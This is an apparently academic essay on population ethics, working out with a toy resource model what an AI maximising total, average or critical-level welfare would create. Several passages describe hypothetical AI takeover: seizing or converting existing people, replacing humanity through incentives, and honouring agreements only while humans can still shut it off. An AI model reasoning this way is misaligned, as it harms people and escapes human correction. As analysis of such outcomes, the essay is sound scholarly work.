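### Hedonium, and pleasure without lives

An AI that equates welfare with pleasure would build *hedonium*, which EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines as the arrangement of the universe's resources that is best for producing pleasurable experience. The article credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, and Bostrom later used it in *Superintelligence*. Shulman also coined *dolorium*, the equivalent for pain. *Utilitronium* is sometimes a synonym for hedonium and sometimes covers whatever has ultimate value, such as satisfied preferences.

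The definition doesn't specify what hedonium would look like. In the model, the 5,000 minds at level 10 count as hedonium, because no other use of the budget produces more total welfare. Most people who use the word instead imagine a nearly uniform substance in permanent ecstasy. That would be the best arrangement only if intense pleasure needs very little supporting machinery.

There is a serious argument that an AI maximizing total pleasure might produce it in minds that don't have lives in the ordinary sense. At present, everything that feels pleasure has a life in which it grows up, remembers the past and looks forward to the future, so increasing pleasure means improving lives. An AI that designs minds could separate the two. Suppose the most efficient pleasure turned out to be the first few seconds after a patient hears that a biopsy was clear. The AI could run those seconds over and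 over without simulating the weeks of worry before the news or the years of health afterwards. Friendship might be wasteful as well. If 1,000 minds each keep a mental picture of all the others, they need 999,000 pictures. The AI could save those resources by isolating every mind and raising its pleasure directly.

In the model, this lowers the overhead. If memory, plans and company account for most of the 100 units, and pleasure needs none of them, the overhead might fall to 1. The AI would then replace its 5,000 minds at level 10 with 500,000 at level 1. If welfare instead consists partly of knowledge, achievement or love, a mind needs the machinery for those things and the overhead stays high. Much of what people find bleak about the total view's future therefore comes from combining the view with hedonism.

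Hedonists can reply that pleasure may require consciousness, which may in turn require a sense of oneself over time, or beliefs and desires. Momentary pleasures would then be impossible, and the AI would have to make something like lives. But relying on this reply makes the value of the future depend on a fact about consciousness that could turn out either way. Anyone who would be appalled to learn that isolated moments of relief are the most efficient option already values something besides pleasure.

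Another reply is that the best experiences may be rich ones, and that a mind's capacity for them may grow faster than the computing power it uses. Hedonium would then consist of a few vast minds, or closely connected ones, with experiences far beyond ours, as in the giant-mind case. This possibility is at least as speculative as hedonium made of momentary pleasures, and nothing known about how welfare scales with computing power rules out either.

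The philosopher David Pearce (2019) argues in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, because an intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news. He prefers minds that still have ups and downs but whose worst moments are better than the best human ones. Such minds could look after the universe, whereas utilitronium, which is uniformly blissful matter, couldn't maintain itself. An AI that did all the maintenance would remove this practical objection, and the utilitronium would depend on it completely.

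Pearce also asks why utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He thinks one reason is that people expect not to survive the conversion, so the bliss would belong to something else. He isn't sure this reaction is reasonable, and points out that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or makes them lose their sense of self.

### Spreading out before filling up

So far we have assumed that the AI has all its resources at once. In practice it would have to collect them by sending self-copying probes from star to star, and decide how thoroughly to develop each place before moving on.

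Trammell (2019) argues in *The potatium shockwave* that the probes would create more total welfare by producing mediocre experiences on many planets than by turning each planet into the best hedonium possible, because each improvement in an experience's quality takes more resources than the last. Similarly, the AI in the model stops improving a mind once creating a new one would add more welfare for the same resources.

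Trammell adds, however, that if the future is finite, the returns on spreading further diminish and the optimum generally moves towards higher quality. In the model, an AI with plenty of energy but only enough time to set up 2,000 minds can give each of them 500 units, which puts them at level 20, for a total of 40,000. If it has time for only 1,000, they reach level 30. Space sets a similar limit, because distant galaxies are receding and the faster ones are permanently out of reach. An AI that ran short of places before it ran short of energy would therefore make larger or happier minds than the basic calculation suggests. If energy ran out first, the answer would stay at 5,000 minds at level 10.

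An AI that spends resources on happiness might lose territory to one that spends everything on spreading. Shulman concluded in 2012 that this disadvantage would be tiny, because the first AI's probes would travel and copy themselves as fast as the competitor's and start making happy minds only after they had claimed the territory.

The extra load would be a set of instructions for later. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a large technical library, so the instructions might add a billionth to its stored data. Most of its mass would be fuel, shielding and machinery, and Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which would matter less than differences in the distances between stars.

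This argument relies on reachable space being finite. If it went on for ever, the slightly faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond. In an expanding universe, the race ends before a tiny difference in speed can produce a large lead. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact over many generations of copying, so the happy probes wouldn't gradually evolve into pure colonisers.

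One remaining difficulty is that civilisations might burn enormous amounts of energy for slight gains in speed, leaving less for minds. Shulman answers that the benefit of extra speed shrinks as space fills up, so there is no reason to burn the last regions. Holding back takes patience that human institutions seldom show, although designers could build it into a machine. The other difficulty is that if claimed territory needs constant defence, civilisations may never be able to devote themselves fully to making minds. But the distances between stars may make attacks slow and use a lot of resources.

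This suggests that an AI with the total view would spend a long early period building a great deal of machinery and few happy minds. During that period, an outside observer could have trouble telling the result from a civilisation that cared only about growth.

### What would happen to people who already exist

In the model, humans produce less welfare per unit of resources than the new minds do. Suppose that 100 people are alive when the AI takes control, and that each needs 2,000 units of resources for the rest of their life and will have 20 units of welfare in that time. If the AI leaves them alone, they contribute 2,000 units of welfare, and the remaining 800,000 units of resources support 4,000 new minds with 40,000 units of welfare, for a total of 42,000. If the AI takes the people's resources as well, the total is 50,000. The total view gives no weight to whose welfare it is or to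 the deaths of the 100 people.

The AI wouldn't need to dislike people to do this. It could offer to turn them into digital minds, but only if the result was as efficient as a mind designed from scratch, and scanning a human brain would take additional resources. Pearce accepts the implication and says that a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium.

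Bostrom estimated that our supercluster could support 10³⁸ human-like minds at any one time, while Earth has about 10¹⁰ people. Even if each person used as many resources as a million digital minds, sparing everyone would reduce the total by only one part in 10²². A human utilitarian would probably treat that loss as negligible and let people live, but an exact maximiser would not accept even a loss that small.

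*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, uses this implication to criticize people who work in AI. It claims that a large fraction of them lean towards total utilitarianism, and that sentient AIs could become real *utility monsters*, beings so good at turning resources into pleasure that the theory would give them everything. It also discusses Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that such beings could receive 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium and argues that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

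The essay's charge is that a utilitarian might gamble with humanity's survival, even without wanting people to die out. It allows that perhaps nobody it names would endorse extinction. But suppose the public votes to keep AIs under human control. A utilitarian who thought this would prevent a blissful cosmos might release an AI that could take over, accepting some risk to humanity for the sake of the larger total. This describes the theory correctly. If the people on Earth are one part in 10²⁸ of the possible total, even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching that total outweighs their survival.

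The evidence about actual people is much weaker. The essay lists shared houses, marriages and links to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. These show who knows whom, and a person can belong to that movement without being a total utilitarian. The essay also cites guesses by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better, and one in twenty because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. The essay makes a stronger case for keeping an unconstrained total view out of an AI's objective than for treating employees as an "insider threat".

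Its proposed alternative, *Eigenism*, weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are. For a human parent, this gives familiar results. An AI might be most closely connected to its own copies, and the rule could then favour them over us. Eigenism would protect people only if somebody also specified that humans' connections are the ones that count.

The most obvious protection is a side constraint, such as a rule that the AI may not kill anyone or take what they need to live. This would prevent direct replacement but not slower forms. Greaves, writing about human population policy, says that coercive measures are arguably impermissible, but that there is a continuum between coercion and mild incentives, and that some policies simply make contraception easier to get. An AI with the total view and a rule against killing could stay at the harmless end of that continuum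 by offering free contraception, excellent entertainment and a generous payment to anyone who chose not to have children. Within a few centuries it could have the whole budget without taking any step that looked like an attack. To prevent this, a constraint would have to protect humanity's future as well as the people now alive.

Moral theories can also let people favour themselves. Dasgupta proposes that each generation give more weight to its own well-being than to that of people who don't yet exist, and insists that this ranking makes sense only from a particular generation's position. Ng (1990) separates ideal morality from self-interest, which he thinks makes utilitarianism easier to accept. Someone who draws this distinction could agree that a world of digital minds would be better and still refuse to die for it. Both ideas give humans a reason to resist replacement, but neither gives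 the AI a reason to hold back, because it doesn't rank outcomes from any particular generation's position and has no human self-interest.

Uncertainty about whether digital minds feel anything gives humans only limited protection. In the example above, a human yields 0.01 units of welfare per unit of resources and a digital mind 0.05. An AI that maximised expected welfare would still favour digital minds if it thought they had more than a 20% chance of being conscious. If they were a million times as efficient as humans, a chance above one in a million would be enough. Uncertainty does give the AI a good reason to wait until it is more confident that digital minds are conscious, because it can convert people later but can't bring them back, and waiting to convert one planet would lose almost no welfare. Human utilitarians often say they are also unsure of utilitarianism itself and would want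 to think for a very long time before acting, but an AI with a fixed axiology would not have that doubt.

That leaves cooperation. Pearce suggests a compromise in which the utilitronium spreads everywhere except through the region where people live. He expects few objections, since hardly anyone today would mind if some rock on the far side of the Moon became blissful. The AI would give up a negligible part of the total, and people would have much less reason to fight it. While humans can still switch the AI off, even a strict maximiser has good reason to accept, because slightly lowering the chance of being stopped raises the expected total more than converting the whole Earth would. Once nobody can stop it, that reason disappears, and the AI will keep the agreement only if something other than the total view makes it.

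## The average view: one supreme mind or many

On the average view, a new mind improves the world only if its life is better than the average of all the others. An AI that held this view and started with an empty universe would make one mind and give it all the resources. But our universe has already contained an enormous number of lives, and an AI that counted them would usually make far more than one mind.

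### Starting from an empty world

In the model, spending the whole budget of 1,000,000 units on a single mind brings it to level 999.95. Two minds would reach 707 each, and ten would reach 316. Every extra mind leaves less for the rest, and on the average view having more minds has no value in itself, so an AI with more resources would make a bigger mind but still only one. Blackorby and colleagues get the same answer in the pure population problem, where the average view selects a population of one however much of the resource there is.

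If population size is a continuous quantity, the problem has no solution. Half a mind with the whole budget would count as having 2,000,000 units per mind, which gives a welfare level of 1,414, and a quarter of a mind would have a higher level still. The AI can't choose a population of zero either, because average welfare would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Dasgupta dismissed the average view partly because it implied an ideal population of zero, which Maskin agrees is absurd. But Maskin thinks this result comes from a doubtful assumption about production, that each additional worker always adds less than the one before. A larger population can specialise more, so output per person may rise with numbers until natural resources run short. In that case, the best population on the average view is finite and above zero, though considerably smaller than on the total view.

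An AI with a fixed budget can't get more resources by adding minds, but minds might benefit from one another's company. Suppose that company multiplies each mind's welfare by the number of minds, up to a limit of 100. The average view then favours 100 minds at level 9,950, while the total view favours 5,000 minds at level 1,000. Whether this matters for an AI depends on whether the benefit requires separate minds. A single mind could divide labour among specialised parts, as a brain does, but it would be harder for it to get the benefits of friendship.

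### Adding lives that nobody can change

Now suppose that 100 people lived and died before the AI took control, with an average welfare of 10. They form a background population, and the average view counts them. One supreme mind would raise the average over all 101 lives to about 20. About 80 minds at level 111 would raise it to 55, because a single excellent life does little to offset 100 mediocre ones. The best choice changes with the size of the background as follows, if its average stays at 10:

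| Background lives | New minds | Level of each new mind | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999.95 | 999.95 |
| 10 | 9 | 333 | 163 |
| 100 | 80 | 111 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 1,181 | 27.3 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,461 | 24.2 | 10.02 |

The numbers settle down as the background grows, and some simple algebra shows why. If the AI adds n minds at level w to Z lives that average c, the average changes by

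n × (w − c) / (Z + n)

The top of this fraction is the value that a critical-level view would give the new minds if its critical level were c. When Z is far larger than n, the bottom is almost the same for every option, so it hardly affects the ranking. The AI then behaves as if it held a critical-level view with the background average as its critical level. (With a critical level of 10, that view would choose about 1,464 minds.)

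Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove this in general and work out how large the background has to be. Take two populations X and Y that the AI could add, and let V be their value on the critical-level view. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view also favours X whenever

Z > [|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)]

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of minds. For a choice between 1,464 minds at level 24 and one mind at level 999.95, the right-hand side is about 72. So 73 past lives at level 10 are enough to make the average view favour the crowd over the supreme mind. Closer comparisons need a much larger background, which is why the table still changes after the first hundred.

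This removes much of the average view's appeal as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas point out that when a large background population averages zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. When the background population is happy, adding miserable lives can be better than adding good ones. If the background average is 50, one new life at −10 falls short of it by 60, while 100 new lives at 40 fall short by a total of 1,000. An AI that could add nobody would do neither, but if its projects were bound to create some minds as a by-product, it would choose the single miserable life over the 100 good ones.

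### How large the real background is

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and other animals vastly outnumber them. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. The same method applied to all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Both figures are deliberately low, since most wild animals live much less than ten years.

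A mouse should arguably count for less than a person. If each mouse-like animal counts as a fiftieth of a person, the mammal figure falls to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

We can only guess at the average welfare of these animals. Most of them died young, so it is probably close to zero, and Tarsney and Thomas think it could well be slightly negative. If it is exactly zero, the critical-level view that the AI ends up imitating is the same as the total view.

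But 5 × 10²⁰ lives are a small background for an AI that could make 10⁵⁸. In the model, if the background average is zero, the best number of new minds n satisfies

1/n = 1/Z + 1/T

where T is the number that the total view would choose (5,000 with our budget). When Z is much smaller than T, n is almost equal to Z. The AI would therefore make roughly one new mind for every vertebrate that has ever lived on Earth. If T were 10⁵⁸, each of these minds would have the resources that the total view would spread over 2 × 10³⁷. It would still use everything within reach, but on a comparatively small number of gigantic minds.

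The AI makes one new mind for each background life because the resources a mind needs are assumed to rise with the square of its welfare. If they rose with welfare to the power 1.1, the AI would make one new mind for every ten background lives, and if they were simply proportional to welfare, it would make only one mind in total. The number of minds also depends heavily on the weight given to a mouse, because the background lives include animals that died long before the AI existed. Using the lowest estimate of background lives, 10¹³, instead of 5 × 10²⁰ would reduce the number of minds in the cosmos by a factor of 50 million.

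Life elsewhere could make the background population much larger. The universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations spread through space in many places, at least 99% of them are beyond the AI's influence. Their populations would outnumber anything the AI could create, so it would act almost exactly on a critical-level view, with the critical level roughly equal to the aliens' average welfare, which nobody knows. If that average were zero, the AI would fill space much as the total view recommends. If it were 1,000, an AI with only the model's 1,000,000 units could not create even one mind above that level, so it would create no one. If the AI had the resources of the cosmos, and a mind at each level needed the same resources as in the model, it would still fill space, but with far fewer minds, each at about level 2,000.

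A large background population also means the average view justifies greater sacrifices by living people for the sake of the future. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10¹⁰ living people with an average welfare of 1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ with an average of 2, and a 50% risk of losing that future. With no background population, reducing the risk by one in 100 million is worth a loss of 0.00000002 units per living person. With 10²⁰ background lives at welfare level zero, it is worth a loss of 0.2 units, a fifth of the living people's welfare. The same loss is justified on a critical-level view and, because the critical level here is zero, on the total view.

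### Counting only the future

A common complaint about the average view, known as the Egyptology objection, is that whether to have a child shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. An AI could avoid this objection by averaging only over lives in its causal future, meaning lives that its choices could still affect. It then wouldn't need to study dinosaurs or search for aliens before it started building.

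Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better and can set an agent against its later self. For example, the AI might first have to create either one life at level 0, which will end before its next decision, or one life at level −1, which will begin after that decision. It would then have to create either three lives at level 5 or one life at level 6.

If the AI has made the life at 0, that life is over by the second decision and no longer counts. The AI then picks the one life at 6, and the average over both stages is 3. If it has made the life at −1, the miserable life is still in its future, and adding three lives at 5 gives a higher average than adding one at 6. The AI picks the three, and the average over both stages is 3.5. At the start, the AI therefore prefers to create the miserable life to control what it will do later. The best combination,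 the life at 0 followed by three at 5, has an average of 3.75, but the AI can reach it only by committing to it in advance, which a machine might find easier than a person does.

An AI that counts everyone is instead vulnerable to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda Galaxy who can exchange only messages. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals with welfare near zero and send proof. The average utilitarians would then have to count a huge background population with average welfare near zero, which would make them act like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong reason to reject the view, since nearly every agent is open to some kind of exploitation. The problem is more serious for an AI whose goals are fixed and known to others.

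### Lifetime averages and averages at a moment

So far the average has covered whole lives, including those that are over. Another of the eleven average views that the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished takes the average welfare of those alive at each moment and adds up these averages over time. Only this second view gives the AI a reason to kill people for being less happy than others.

Suppose that 50 people are on course for lives at welfare level 15 and another 50 for lives at level 5. Killing the second group halfway through their lives cuts their welfare to 2.5 each. They still count in the lifetime average, which falls from 10 to 8.75, but the average at every later moment rises from 10 to 15.

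A lifetime average can protect people better than the total view does, but it doesn't make them entirely safe, because the AI could still want their resources. The 100 people in the previous section each needed 2,000 units of resources for the rest of their lives and would gain 20 units of welfare. If their lives so far average 10, the AI can reach an average of at most 55 by taking their resources and 62 by leaving them alone. Another unit of welfare takes 222 units of resources in a mind at level 111 but only 100 in a human, so the resources add more welfare if the humans keep them.

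This protection weakens as the background grows, because the AI then makes smaller minds that need fewer resources for each improvement. Once the new minds are below level 50, adding welfare to them takes fewer resources than adding it to the humans, and the AI takes the humans' resources, as it would under the total view.

With a momentary average, the AI goes back to making one supreme mind. The dead don't count, and anyone less happy than the supreme mind lowers the average for as long as they live. Aliens alive at the same time would still count. But under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so the designers would have to specify what "at the same time" means across a galaxy.

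The philosopher Kalle Grill proposes a compromise that adds up the average welfare of each generation. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears argue in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that it escapes only the most literal form of the Egyptology objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. An AI could also exploit the formula by changing birth dates. Suppose one generation has two people, at welfare levels 10 and 4, and the next has one person at level 2. The averages are 7 and 2, which add up to 9. If the person at level 4 is born a generation later instead, the averages are 10 and 3, which add up to 13, although nobody is better off.

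### Uncertainty and the solipsism argument

The AI would not know the size of the background population, and on the average view this uncertainty pushes it back towards a very small population. The extreme case is solipsism, the hypothesis that only oneself exists. Tarsney argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that nobody should give this hypothesis a probability much below one in a billion, given how little we know about metaphysics.

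He imagines an average utilitarian called Ava who can either take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units each to 1,000 others. If the world is as it seems and has contained 10¹⁸ lives, the generous choice raises the average by 10⁻¹² and the selfish one by 10⁻¹⁸. If solipsism is true, the generous choice achieves nothing and the selfish one raises the average by a full unit. If Ava gives solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the selfish choice has an expected value of about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times that of the generous one.

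An AI that could feel pleasure might reason in the same way and spend the budget on itself, but one that was certain it felt nothing could not, since a world containing only that AI would have no welfare. The problem is more general than solipsism. Tarsney gives the example of a 1% chance that the universe will only ever contain 10²⁰ lives and a 99% chance that it will contain 10⁵⁰. After weighting by probability, the same improvement in someone's life matters about 10²⁸ times as much in the smaller universe, so an average utilitarian should act almost as if the larger one were impossible.

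In the model, with a million background lives at level 10, the AI makes 1,461 minds. But if it thinks the chance that there are no background lives is more than about one in 50,000, making one supreme mind has a higher expected value. An AI that maximises expected value exactly could therefore be nearly sure that animals had been conscious and still build the one supreme mind it would build if they hadn't been.

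Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't solve this, because the chance of a small population need not be tiny. Another proposal divides the expected total welfare by the expected number of lives. This avoids the problem but can favour an option that is worse in every case. For example, two options might depend on a fair coin toss. The first creates one life at welfare 10 on heads and nine at 20 on tails, and the second creates nine at 11 on heads and one at 21 on tails. The second has the higher average either way, but under the proposed rule the first scores 19 and the second 12.

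*Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the self-indication assumption, a rule that treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. For Ava, 10¹⁸ lives would multiply the odds against solipsism by 10¹⁸, which cancels the effect of dividing by that population. This would help an AI only if it counted itself as an observer. The rule also favours an infinite population over any finite one, and infinite populations create problems for both the average and the total view.

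### If the population is infinite

Many cosmologists think that space may go on forever, in which case it probably contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many unhappy ones. Their total welfare is undefined because it depends on the order in which we add them. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, and we add one of each at a time, the running total keeps returning to zero. If we add two happy lives for every unhappy one, the total grows without limit, although the lives are the same.

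Even a clearly infinite total would be useless as a goal, because adding a finite amount does not change it. In *Infinite ethics*, Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarianism would treat ending world hunger and causing a famine as equally good in such a world. He adds that the average view has the same problem, since a finite number of lives cannot change an average over infinitely many.

Pivato (2023) nevertheless defends averages in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*. He starts from some point in spacetime, averages the welfare of everyone within a certain distance, and lets the distance grow without limit. If the average approaches a fixed number, that number is the value of the world. The method can fail when good and bad lives come in ever larger blocks. Suppose a good life counts as 1 and a bad life as −1. With one good life and one bad, then two good and two bad, then four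 good and four bad, and so on, the average keeps rising to about a third and falling back to zero.

To get a usable ranking, Pivato has to give up the seemingly obvious principle that a world is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Suppose that infinitely many people are at level 1 and infinitely many are at level 0, and we raise one person from 0 to 1. The principle implies that the new world is better. But there are still infinitely many people at each level, so the new world is a rearrangement of the old one, and strict impartiality implies that the two are equally good. No axiology can fully satisfy both principles. On Pivato's view, improving any finite number of lives in an infinite universe leaves the value of the world unchanged.

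In a universe with infinitely many lives, the average view is useless as a goal for an AI that can affect only a finite region, because every action has the same score, though it may be acceptable as a way to compare whole universes. The total view is no better as a goal, since the AI would be comparing sums that are infinite or undefined. In both cases, what the AI built would depend on its designers' rule for breaking ties, which they might never have expected to matter. The AI might also put all its resources into speculative physics, because any chance of affecting infinitely many lives would outweigh every finite benefit. Bostrom calls this kind of problem "fanaticism".

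The obvious fix is to compare only what differs between the options. *Infinite utility* (2021) discusses proposals that add up welfare in order of position in space and time. If two worlds differ only in the AI's region, the gap between their running totals stays constant beyond a certain distance, and the AI can choose the world with the larger total. This restores the total view's earlier choices, but it makes the value of a world depend on where people are.

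For the average view, Tarsney and Thomas suggest applying the critical-level view directly to the lives the AI can affect. Their theorem describes what happens as the background grows towards infinity, and here the background would already be infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps the average but measures it finely enough that a finite change moves it by an infinitesimal amount. Ranking the AI's options by those changes gives the same result, because n × (w − c) is still the only part of the formula that differs appreciably between them.

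Either repair would let the AI act, but only if someone includes it before the goal is fixed. The AI also needs a value for c, the average over every life in an infinite universe, but it may be able to observe only the lives on one planet.

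## Critical-level views: a threshold that can fill space or empty it

In a large universe, an AI with the average view acts as if it had a critical level that depends on how well strangers live. On a critical-level view, the designers choose the level, and the AI subtracts it from each life's welfare. If the level is 10, a life at 12 adds 2 to the value of the world, and a life at 8 takes away 2, even though that life is good for whoever lives it.

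### Fewer and happier minds

With a critical level of α, the value of filling the model's budget with minds at level w is

V(w) = 1,000,000 × (w − α) / (100 + w²)

The slope is zero when w² − 2αw − 100 = 0, so the best welfare level is

w = α + √(α² + 100)

With a critical level of 10, the AI gives each mind a welfare level of 24.1. Each mind takes about 683 units of resources, so the AI makes about 1,464 of them, compared with 5,000 minds at level 10 under the total view. It keeps improving each mind until another unit of welfare takes 48 units of resources, instead of 20 under the total view, because a new mind adds value only if its welfare is above 10.

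| Critical level | Best welfare level | Number of minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 4,019 | 49,000 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 2,764 | 44,700 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 1,464 | 35,400 |
| 50 | 101 | 97 | 9,800 |
| 100 | 200 | 25 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | None | 0 | 0 |

The last row is empty only because the budget is too small for even one mind above level 1,000.

The pattern holds for any cost curve. Blackorby and colleagues note that a higher critical level means a smaller optimal population in any population problem. Raising the level by one unit lowers the value of a population by one for each mind in it, so larger populations lose more than smaller ones. The increase can therefore make a smaller population better than the previous optimum, but not a larger one.

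Like a lifetime average, a high critical level can protect existing people by making the new minds so large that improving them takes more resources than improving humans. In the earlier example with 100 people, this happens once the critical level is above 24. At a level of 10, the AI still takes the people's resources.

Results are less smooth in an economy that grows. In *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, Renström and Spataro study an economy that accumulates capital and whose population growth can vary between a biological maximum and a minimum set by accidental births. The best growth rate is the fastest possible under the total view and the slowest possible under the average view. Under a critical-level view, the best rate is in between only if the critical level lies within a certain range. Otherwise it is one of the two extremes.

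Renström and Spataro's model also includes what newcomers produce. A mind that produces more than it consumes can be worth creating even if its welfare is below the critical level, and they point out that this holds even for a life not worth living. An AI might therefore create miserable workers if their output made enough happiness possible elsewhere. The total view has the same implication. An AI would have no reason to create such workers if it could build machines without feelings that did the work equally well.

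The critical level affects how much the AI cares about survival, too. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, compares two donations in a world with a 10% risk of extinction and an expected 10¹⁶ future people at level 10 if humanity survives. One donation lowers the risk to 9.9%, and the other raises average welfare to 10.01. The total view favours the first, by 9.010 × 10¹⁶ to 9.009 × 10¹⁶. With a critical level of 4, each future life at level 10 counts for only 6, and the second wins by 5.409 × 10¹⁶ to 5.406 × 10¹⁶. (Thornley gives the lower risk as 9.99%, but his sums use 9.9%. At 9.99%, the second donation would win on both views.)

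### From a full cosmos to an empty one

Now suppose no life can have welfare above 8, perhaps because every physical system has a limit to how much it can enjoy. An AI with the total view makes 6,097 minds at level 8 and still gets 98% of the welfare it could have had without the limit. An AI with a critical level of 10 values the same population at about −12,200 and an empty world at zero, so it creates nobody.

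The switch is abrupt. If the limit were 10.1, the AI would make 4,950 minds, and if it were 9.9 it would make none. Anyone who cares whether the future contains people would see an enormous difference between these outcomes, but the AI is almost indifferent between them. By its standard, the 4,950 minds have a total value of only 495, compared with about 20,700 for what it would build with no limit.

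The AI wouldn't kill the people who are already alive, because the critical level is still subtracted for someone who has died. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) gives an example with a critical level of 2 and two people, whose lifetime welfare is 4 and 1. Together they contribute (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Ending the second life early, so that its lifetime welfare is zero, lowers the total to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. If the second person had never existed, the total would have been 2, so it would have been better not to create them, even though ending their life early makes things worse.

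Each birth, however, counts as a loss of at least 2 if no child can have a life above 8, so the AI has a reason to prevent it. A mouse whose whole life is at level 0.1 counts as a loss of 9.9, so the AI could gain a great deal by its own standard if it stopped wild animals from breeding. Designers could give each species its own level, a possibility related to the subject of *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* (Cato and Ishida, 2022). But somebody would still have to decide which level applies to a new kind of mind that the AI invents.

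How, then, could anyone choose the number? There is a good argument that it should be positive. Blackorby and colleagues combine six conditions:

- It doesn't matter which person has which welfare level.
- Making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
- Small changes in welfare don't cause jumps in the ranking of populations of the same size.
- People whose existence and welfare are the same in both options make no difference to which is better.
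- In at least one case, adding a person at some welfare level leaves the world exactly as good as before.
- The repugnant conclusion is false.

The only rankings based on welfare that satisfy all six conditions are critical-level views with a positive level (including versions that give extra weight to the badly off). Adopting one means giving up the idea that adding a happy person always makes the world better. The argument for accepting this is that a person who never exists has no interests and can't lose anything.

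The theorem doesn't fix the size of the level, and 0.001 satisfies the conditions as well as 1,000 does. Blackorby and colleagues describe the level as the minimum acceptable for a new life, so designers could ask which lives they would be content to bring about, but people would give very different answers. A low level is open to a version of the old objection, since enough lives just above it outweigh any number of excellent ones, while a high level rules out lives that most people would be glad to have. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) recounts the philosopher John Broome's argument that any single level is hard to identify and justify.

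Designers could instead choose the critical level by working backwards from the future they want. In the model, someone who wants 1,464 minds at level 24 would set it at 10. But this requires knowing how many resources a life needs at each level of welfare and how good a life can physically be, and nobody knows either. If no life above level 10 were possible, the same setting would leave the universe empty.

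An error in measuring welfare has the same effect as a wrong critical level. If the AI's measurements are 3 units too low, it mistakes lives at 12 for lives at 9 and creates nobody. If they are 3 units too high, it mistakes lives at 8 for lives at 11 and fills space with minds that its designers thought it better not to create. An AI that measures every life at half its true welfare behaves as if its critical level were twice as high. This error of scale doesn't affect the total view, because halving every number leaves the ranking unchanged.

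### One charge for each life

With a critical level of 10, one life with a welfare of 100 contributes 90, and ten lives with a welfare of 10 each contribute nothing. The AI therefore prefers one long life to several short ones with the same total welfare. Blackorby and colleagues insist on applying the critical level to whole lives, because applying it to each period would give the AI a reason to end any life whose remaining years fell below that level.

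This leaves a large loophole. Suppose that a stretch of life worth w takes 100 + w² units of resources, and that the welfare of successive stretches adds up. The AI could run 5,000 stretches worth 10 each as one life, which would contribute 49,990, more than twice as much as 1,464 separate minds. If each life has time for only 50 stretches, the AI makes 98 lives, with each stretch worth about 10.2. Moment by moment, this is almost exactly what the total view would produce.

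The loophole can also lead the AI to fill a cosmos it would otherwise leave empty. A limit of 8 makes every new life count against the outcome only if it applies to the life as a whole. If it applies to each stretch of a life, a life with two stretches can be worth 16, which exceeds the critical level of 10 and adds 6 to the value of the outcome.

So the AI has to know where one life ends and another begins. Thornley argues that this is a problem for critical-level views. He imagines a machine that replaces some of the cells of a man called Emile with those of Leah, a person who exists only as a digital file. The machine's settings run from 0, which changes nothing, to 1,000, which leaves nothing of Emile. Emile's life before he enters is worth 5, and the life of whoever walks out is worth 4.

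With a critical level of 4, these two stretches contribute 9 − 4 = 5 if they belong to one life, but only (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if they belong to two. So using the machine is better than giving Emile an ordinary life worth 8 in the first case, but worse than giving him one worth 6 in the second. If there is a sharp boundary between one life and two, then at some point on the dial, replacing a few more cells changes the contribution from 5 to 1.

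Defenders could let the charge grow gradually as the setting rises. Thornley replies with a case in which a scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun, with a life worth 9, or a new person, with a life worth 10. The new person contributes 6. The duplicate contributes 9 if he resumes Tutankhamun's old life and 5 if he starts a new one. If the charge is gradual, the duplicate is the better choice only when his charge is below 3, so the scientist may have to find out how closely he resembles Tutankhamun, perhaps even whether Tutankhamun liked honey. Yet many people prefer critical-level views to the average view because they seemed to make research on ancient Egypt unnecessary.

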